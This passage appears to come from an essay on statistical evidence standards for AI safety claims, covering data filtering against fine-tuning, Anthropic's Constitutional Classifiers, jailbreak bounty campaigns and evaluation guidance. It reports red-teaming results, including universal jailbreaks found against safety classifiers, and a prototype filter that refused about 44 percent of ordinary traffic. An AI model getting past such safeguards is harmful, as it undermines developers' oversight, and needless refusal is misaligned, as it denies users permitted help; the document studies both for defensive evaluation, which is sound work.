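| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

These are averages over three fine-tuning seeds, but Glarou and Jaggi state that they used a single pretraining seed. The result for document filtering hardly changed across four separately trained models, so luck in pretraining probably doesn't explain a twentyfold advantage. The evidence that DETER's advantage grows with model size is weaker, because it relies on one DETER model per size and the researchers used a different suppression strength for the largest.

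These results do not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently. Document filtering withstood 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance*, while 0.10 million tokens were enough to undo it in the other study. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer exam questions. The other study measured how well the model predicted medical text, which it may be able to relearn largely by picking up vocabulary and style. The studies also differed in topic, filter and model size.

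The number of tokens a defence withstands therefore means little without the test used to decide when it has failed. Even by DETER's own measure, the barrier isn't high in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model.

These three studies show that acquiring certain knowledge takes more work, but not how often a deployed model would give someone dangerous help. None of them supports a bound claim or a claim about use.

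### Screening prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the best-documented filter in use, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at Anthropic. The system starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use the list to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

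The researchers first tested a prototype on people. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten. Participants still got some harmful information, and four reports succeeded on even the most resistant question. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

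An improved version of the classifiers refused much less, but the researchers tested it on automatically generated prompts instead of repeating the thousands of hours of human testing they had done on the earlier version. On those prompts, the improved classifiers cut attack success from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

The paper's held-out set has 5,681 prompts, all aimed at ten questions. If the prompts were independent, the 95 percent interval around 4.4 percent would be 3.9 to 4.9. With a correlation of only 0.01 between prompts aimed at the same question, it would be about 3.0 to 5.8. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. None of this could account for a fall from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, so the checkpoint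 claim is secure for attacks of this kind.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the prompts. The automated set included only prompts that had worked on a model without safety training. A random sample of prompts from the human campaign succeeded only about 14 percent of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Many of these prompts had changed the meaning of the question. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2 percent, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5 percent.

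Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, adds the results of a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days. By the end, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four had passed every level, and one of those four had found a universal jailbreak.

One success in 339 (0.3 percent) is consistent with the earlier failure of all 183 testers, which gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent on the share of such people who would succeed. But even 0.3 percent is a problem if the successful attacker can share the method with everyone else.

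### Several filters on the same outputs

A filter that runs on a model's answers decides which ones get through without changing the model. An evaluator can therefore record the answers to a set of prompts, have a person label each answer once, and run two such filters on all of them. Variation between pretraining runs doesn't affect this comparison. Pretraining filters can't be compared this way, because each one produces a different model, which writes different answers.

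Anthropic describes the 0.38-point rise in refusals as not statistically significant, with error bars calculated separately for each refusal rate. But a filter that only blocks answers can't reduce refusals. If both systems handled the same answers, the rise consists of about 19 conversations that the classifiers blocked and the model alone would not have refused. In that case, the rise is certainly real, and the 95 percent interval for its size is about 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points.

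Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this kind of comparison to develop the next version. They ran several classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers whose data they had kept out of training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of a collection of ordinary chats, so that none could look better just by refusing more.

The best system combined a separate classifier with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The researchers chose the mixing weights using the same exchanges they tested the system on, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference.

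The attackers in those exchanges were not trying to beat the new filter, so the researchers also ran new human campaigns. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals below treat high-risk jailbreaks as independent events:

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
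| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The final version has the lowest rate, but the P value for its difference from the previous generation is about 0.3. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about four high-risk jailbreaks. The campaigns also differed because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward for the last two systems, and changed the guarded model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The recorded exchanges are therefore better evidence than the campaigns that the new design is an improvement, though the campaigns are more useful for estimating how much effort it takes to break.

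Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the paid campaign had not found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A campaign that finds no universal jailbreak therefore supports a bound only for attackers with similar skills, tools and time.

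A claim about a classifier design, rather than about one trained classifier, would require training each design several times. This would take far less computation than repeating pretraining, and the researchers say that probes are so quick to train that they can test several variants at once. They could train five versions of each classifier with different seeds and run them all on the same 7,000 exchanges. The published comparisons don't report how much results vary between seeds, although Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data generally improved robustness, which suggests that the gains are not just due to chance in a single training run.

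The strongest evidence from real use is about refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. It therefore needlessly refused at most 1 in 2,000 queries on that traffic, and presumably fewer, since some of the flagged queries were probably harmful. They compare this with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop did not come from the new design.

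The month of traffic doesn't give a violation rate, because the flags don't show how many harmful answers the filter missed.

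## A recommended standard of evidence

A standard has to set separate requirements for each kind of claim, because good evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another. The formulas behind the table are established statistics, but the minimum of five training runs, the tail measures and the wording are recommendations, and others could reasonably choose differently.

| | Checkpoint claim | Method claim | Bound claim | Claim about use |
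|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of replication | Unrelated request | Training run | Independent answer, or a whole attack campaign | Conversation in real use |
| Training runs | The two checkpoints | From a power calculation, at least 5 per method | The released checkpoint | The released checkpoint |
| Test size | Power formula for two rates, times the design effect | Enough that the prompts add less variance than the runs | 3/limit with no violations, 4.7/limit with one, times the design effect | At least 3/limit replayed conversations before release, and as many real ones afterwards |
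| Grader validation | Human labels for random answers from both models | The same, spread over all runs | Sensitivity on known violations of that kind, and people read every flagged answer | Human labels for real answers, before and after release |
| Tail measure | Number of severe violations | Worst run, and share of runs above a limit | Separate bound for each severe kind of violation | Severe violations per day |
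| Permitted wording | "B violated less often than A on this test" | "The method lowered the rate by x points on average (interval)" | "The rate on these inputs is below x, with 95 percent confidence" | "We forecast a rate below x in use, and in the first month it was y" |

Only the method claim requires repeated training. A company can make the other three claims about a model it trained once, as long as it doesn't credit the method.

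Each method needs a minimum of five runs, and even five would often miss a fall from 8 to 5 percent. Three runs can be enough for a very large effect, but researchers rarely know beforehand that the effect will be large. The runs should also start at the stage the claim covers. A claim about base models in general should be tested on at least three of them. Using three cut the error by about two fifths in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

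*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems, is a good example of how to word a bound carefully. It reports no false positives among 20 components, gives the upper limit on the false positive rate as 13.9 percent, and compares that with a tolerance of 20 percent set beforehand. It then warns readers not to conclude that the evaluator has no false positives. Its label for this result, "safety confirmed", is less careful, since a tolerance of 10 percent would have produced the opposite verdict from the same data.

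### How low the rate has to be

No single limit suits every violation. An insult does less harm than working instructions for a bomb, and the same rate means more violations on a busier service. The limit should therefore come from the number of violations that would be tolerable:

tolerable rate = tolerated violations per day / answers per day

The tolerated numbers in this table are invented:

| Violation | Tolerated number | Tolerable rate at 100,000 answers a day | Tolerable rate at 100 million a day | Clean answers needed at 100 million a day |
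|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting answer | 100 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Working instructions for a small bomb | 1 every 10 days | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction | 1 every 100 years | 1 in 3.65 billion | 1 in 3.65 trillion | 11 trillion |

Statistics can't determine which numbers to tolerate, so somebody has to choose them and defend the choice in public. Other industries already do this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets for specific categories of consequence before they enter service. Applying this idea to language models is a recommendation.

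The formula needs a maximum rate for small services. If a service gives 1,000 answers a day, tolerating 100 insults a day would allow one answer in ten to be insulting. The developer also has to recalculate the limit when traffic grows.

Testing on harmful requests makes some of these limits easier to verify. If one message in a million asks how to build a bomb, and no other message ever produces such instructions, a limit of 1 in 1 billion answers becomes 1 in 1,000 of those requests, and about 3,000 independent requests answered without such instructions would be enough. This calculation requires knowing how common the requests are and testing with realistic ones. For weapons of mass destruction, counting harmful answers is impractical at any realistic share of requests, so the safety claim needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge.

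A limit also doesn't settle how sure the developer should be before acting. Kaur derives this from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O₀ the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release makes sense only if the test multiplies those odds by at most

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, the test has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe to 1 to 100. That takes 915 answers with no violations if an unsafe model violates on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005 percent, it takes 92,097. The usual 95 percent confidence may therefore be too low for the most serious harms.

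### The procedure

1. **Write down the claim and the analysis before testing.** The plan should name the main outcome, the inputs, the number of attempts, the smallest difference that matters and the result that would refute the claim. Ten governments and the like belong to a network that issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends that evaluators even draft and approve the report of results before they start work on the model. The plan should also settle how to count missing results. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), none of 281 results from coding agents changed for the worse when researchers re-ran them under an offline policy. A planned check counted as losses another 11 that the researchers had failed to reproduce even without the restriction, and the weighted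 loss rate rose from zero to 3.9 percent, above their preset threshold of 3 percent. They concluded that the study gave no assurance of safety.

2. **Hold out the test inputs.** The same network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, but adds that absolute size matters more. For a safety comparison, it is better to reserve as many prompts as the power calculation requires and tune on the rest. All phrasings of a request belong on the same side of the split.

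3. **Retrain the baseline as a control.** The developer should train the old method again with new seeds, as many times as the new one and with equal tuning. Comparing the new models with the old released checkpoint would favour them, because attacks collected on one model work less well on a retrained copy.

4. **Report every run and the worst one.** This includes runs that the developer stopped early or discarded. Readers can calculate an average from a full list, but they can't recover a bad run from an average.

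5. **Give counts with intervals.** "No harmful outputs observed" should become "0 of 520, upper bound 0.57 percent". Companies rarely publish enough for this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that came with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

6. **State the stopping rule.** Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes sampling until the confidence interval reaches a preset width or the money runs out. This is clear and economical, but it suits rare violations badly. With a target width of 1 percentage point and the Wilson interval, a test with no violations stops after about 380 answers, while a test with one violation continues to about 545. The rule therefore tends to stop while the developer is lucky. A fixed number of answers or an anytime-valid test avoids this.

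7. **Check the forecast after release.** The developer should publish the expected rate in use, then measure it with the same grader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. A forecast should lapse in the same way if the developer changes the system prompt, adds tools or replaces the model.

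Held-out tests, intervals and stopping rules are long established. The evidence for retraining the baseline comes mainly from one study of small models, and the evidence for forecasting comes mainly from a few releases by one company, so new results could change these two recommendations.

### The developer's test, done again

The developer wants to show that its new safety training lowers violations from about 8 to 5 percent. It has one base model and a service with 100 million answers a day. This design would do it:

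| Part of the study | Size |
|---|---|
| Post-training runs | 12 with the old method and 12 with the new, all with new seeds |
| Harmful prompts | 2,000 unrelated requests in two phrasings each, one answer per prompt from every model |
| Benign prompts | 4,000, one answer per prompt from every model |
| Human labels | For each method, 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged answers, chosen at random |
| Bomb requests, for the released checkpoint | 3,000 independent requests |
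| Replayed conversations, for the released checkpoint | 2 million |

The number of runs follows from the variance of the difference between the two methods. In squared percentage points, it has three parts:

- Variation between runs contributes 2 × 2²/12, or 0.67, if the standard deviation is 2 points. That is close to what Chang and colleagues' figures imply for post-training seeds, and probably generous, because their models complied with far more requests.
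- The prompts contribute at most 0.33, with a correlation of 0.1 between the two phrasings of a request.
- Grader error contributes about 0.11, if people confirm nine out of ten flags and find a violation in 1 of every 200 unflagged answers.

The total variance is 1.11, so the standard error is 1.05 points and the power to detect a 3-point fall is about 80 percent. With five runs per method, the power would be about half. If the two phrasings are much more alike than assumed, the developer needs more requests.

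All 24 models answer the same prompts, so a t-test on their 24 violation rates would leave out the random variation that comes from the choice of prompts. The analysis has to estimate that variation separately and add it, using the difference between the methods on each prompt, averaged over the runs. It must also correct each method's violation rate using human labels of that method's own answers.

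The benign prompts show whether the new method merely refuses more often. Before the study, the developer sets a limit on the rise in refusals, such as 1 percentage point. If both methods have a true refusal rate of 2 percent on these prompts, and the rate varies by about half a percentage point between runs, the study has about an 85 percent chance of showing that any rise is below the limit.

Suppose the results come out much as hoped. The developer could then write:

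> We did 12 post-training runs per method on our base model. The new method lowered the average violation rate on held-out harmful requests, with one attempt per request, from 7.8 to 5.0 percent (difference 2.8 points, 95 percent interval 0.7 to 4.9). The violation rate in its worst run was 8.6 percent. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose by less than 1 point.

The sentence about the worst run matters to anyone who plans to use the method once. Even if none of the 12 runs had exceeded 10 percent, up to 22 percent of future runs might exceed it.

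To release a model, the developer picks one of the 12 new checkpoints by a rule in the plan and tests it on new prompts, because a lucky score may have helped it get picked. The developer will probably have trouble writing 3,000 distinct bomb requests for this test. If it manages only 500 and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.6 percent. At 100 such requests a day, that would allow six successes every ten days, when the limit is one. The developer could publish "0 of 500, upper bound 0.6 percent", but it couldn't say that the model meets the limit without more test requests or a filter with evidence of its own.

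For the claim about use, the invented traffic from earlier gives about 6 violations per million answers. Two million replayed conversations would contain about 12, which gives an interval of 3 to 10.5 per million. The developer could register a forecast of 6 per million and declare in advance that a rate above 24 per million would refute it. That fourfold margin would have covered 19 of the 20 categories in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4.

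Showing that the new checkpoint violates less often in use than the old one (6 violations per million answers against 9) would take about 13 million answers from each, with users assigned at random. People would have to read every flagged answer, because a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100,000 would produce about 10 false alarms per million answers, which is more than the number of violations.

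A developer that lacks the resources for any of this can still publish a statement such as "Our new checkpoint produced violations on 50 of 1,000 prompts and our old one on 80. We trained each once, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the method."

### What existing guidance asks for

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. Recht (2025) recounts in *standard error of what now* that the 2021 version gave repeated runs with different random seeds as its example. The NeurIPS guidelines now accept several sources of variation, including the split between training and test data, as long as authors say which one they used. Researchers who train one model per method and compute error bars over the test prompts can therefore truthfully answer "yes". They can also answer "no" because more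 runs would cost too much, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

Recht considers even this excessive. He argues that the big advances in machine learning owed little to statistical tests, and that a machine solving a single hard problem is interesting without error bars. He is right about discoveries of that kind, and one severe violation likewise proves that a model can commit it. But looking at individual answers can't establish that violations are rare or have become rarer, because those are claims about rates. Recht accepts statistical tests for approving medicines, and deciding whether to release a model to millions of people is more like approving a medicine than reviewing a conference paper.

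In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), whose practices it describes as preliminary and voluntary. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft names two sources of variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of test items. Those are reasonable for evaluating a finished model but not enough for a claim about a method. The researchers ask for repeated attempts at every task, and for reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and recommends power analysis and checking graders against human judgment. However, it excludes tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, and most measurements of violation rates fall into those categories.

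*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report the number of test items and evaluation runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any comparison of an automated grader with people or other graders. They should also state what result would have refuted their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and what they predict for the near future. Few other guides are this demanding. But the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet it in full by clearly describing a weak test.

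*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators of all kinds report confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, disclose how much people checked automated graders, and state any conflict of interest. It also advises keeping a large part of each test set private. One of its examples needs care because it compares scores of 83 and 87 by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap instead of using a paired test.

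| Guidance | Applies to | Variation it asks about | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Research papers | Any source, if stated | Optional |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Answers and test items | Not among the two sources |
| STREAM | Tests of chemical and biological capabilities | Uncertainty and number of evaluation runs | Not requested |
| ISED | AI evaluations in general | Similar questions | Not requested |

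None of the four requires the evidence needed to support a claim that a learning method is safe. Three of them were written for people who evaluate existing models, so the omission is more a gap in coverage than a mistake.

### Objections

The standard doesn't require companies to repeat the pretraining of their largest models, which they can't do. Many safety methods are applied in post-training, which costs much less to repeat. For a pretraining method, a company can repeat the experiment with small models, train one large model, and report clearly which result comes from repeated runs and which from a single run. The claim that the method works on average at the largest size would remain unsupported, perhaps for years, however expensive the missing evidence is.

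Developers can also game fixed thresholds. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage this, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests for its diesel cars. A developer could tune a model to the test, pick a lenient grader, or set the tolerated number too high. This is harder if the test prompts are private, the counts are published, and someone other than the developer sets the tolerated number. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to choose their own measures, under terms that stop companies from picking whichever auditor is likely to favour them. These remedies are only partial, because auditors cannot yet reach the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, at which they could rule out serious deception by the company.

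Strict standards need not delay useful safeguards, which is a third worry, because developers can adopt a safeguard while researchers collect the runs needed to support a claim about it. The developer's original result was an improvement of 3 points with a standard error of about 3. If the two methods cost the same and refuse equally often, that result is reason enough to use the new one today. Kaur's cost ratio leads to the same answer, since adopting a harmless safeguard that doesn't help does little harm, while delaying a good one may do a lot. The company needs stronger evidence if it wants to remove another safeguard on the grounds that the new training makes it unnecessary.

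The objection with the most force is that statistics cannot settle validity. A model might violate only on inputs that are almost absent from the test and common in use, in which case a clean test of any size puts no limit on the rate in use. Kaur also found a measurable gap between tests and ordinary use. By a measure based on shared words, prompts from two popular benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to 9,089 real user queries. (The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.)

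This objection cannot be resolved by increasing the sample size. The standard can only require a separate argument that the test resembles use, with some evidence for it: expert review of the prompts, attack campaigns that succeed against models known to be unsafe, and earlier forecasts that proved accurate. Judging that argument will remain partly a matter of opinion, especially for a model with new abilities, because people may use it in ways that don't appear in any earlier conversation.
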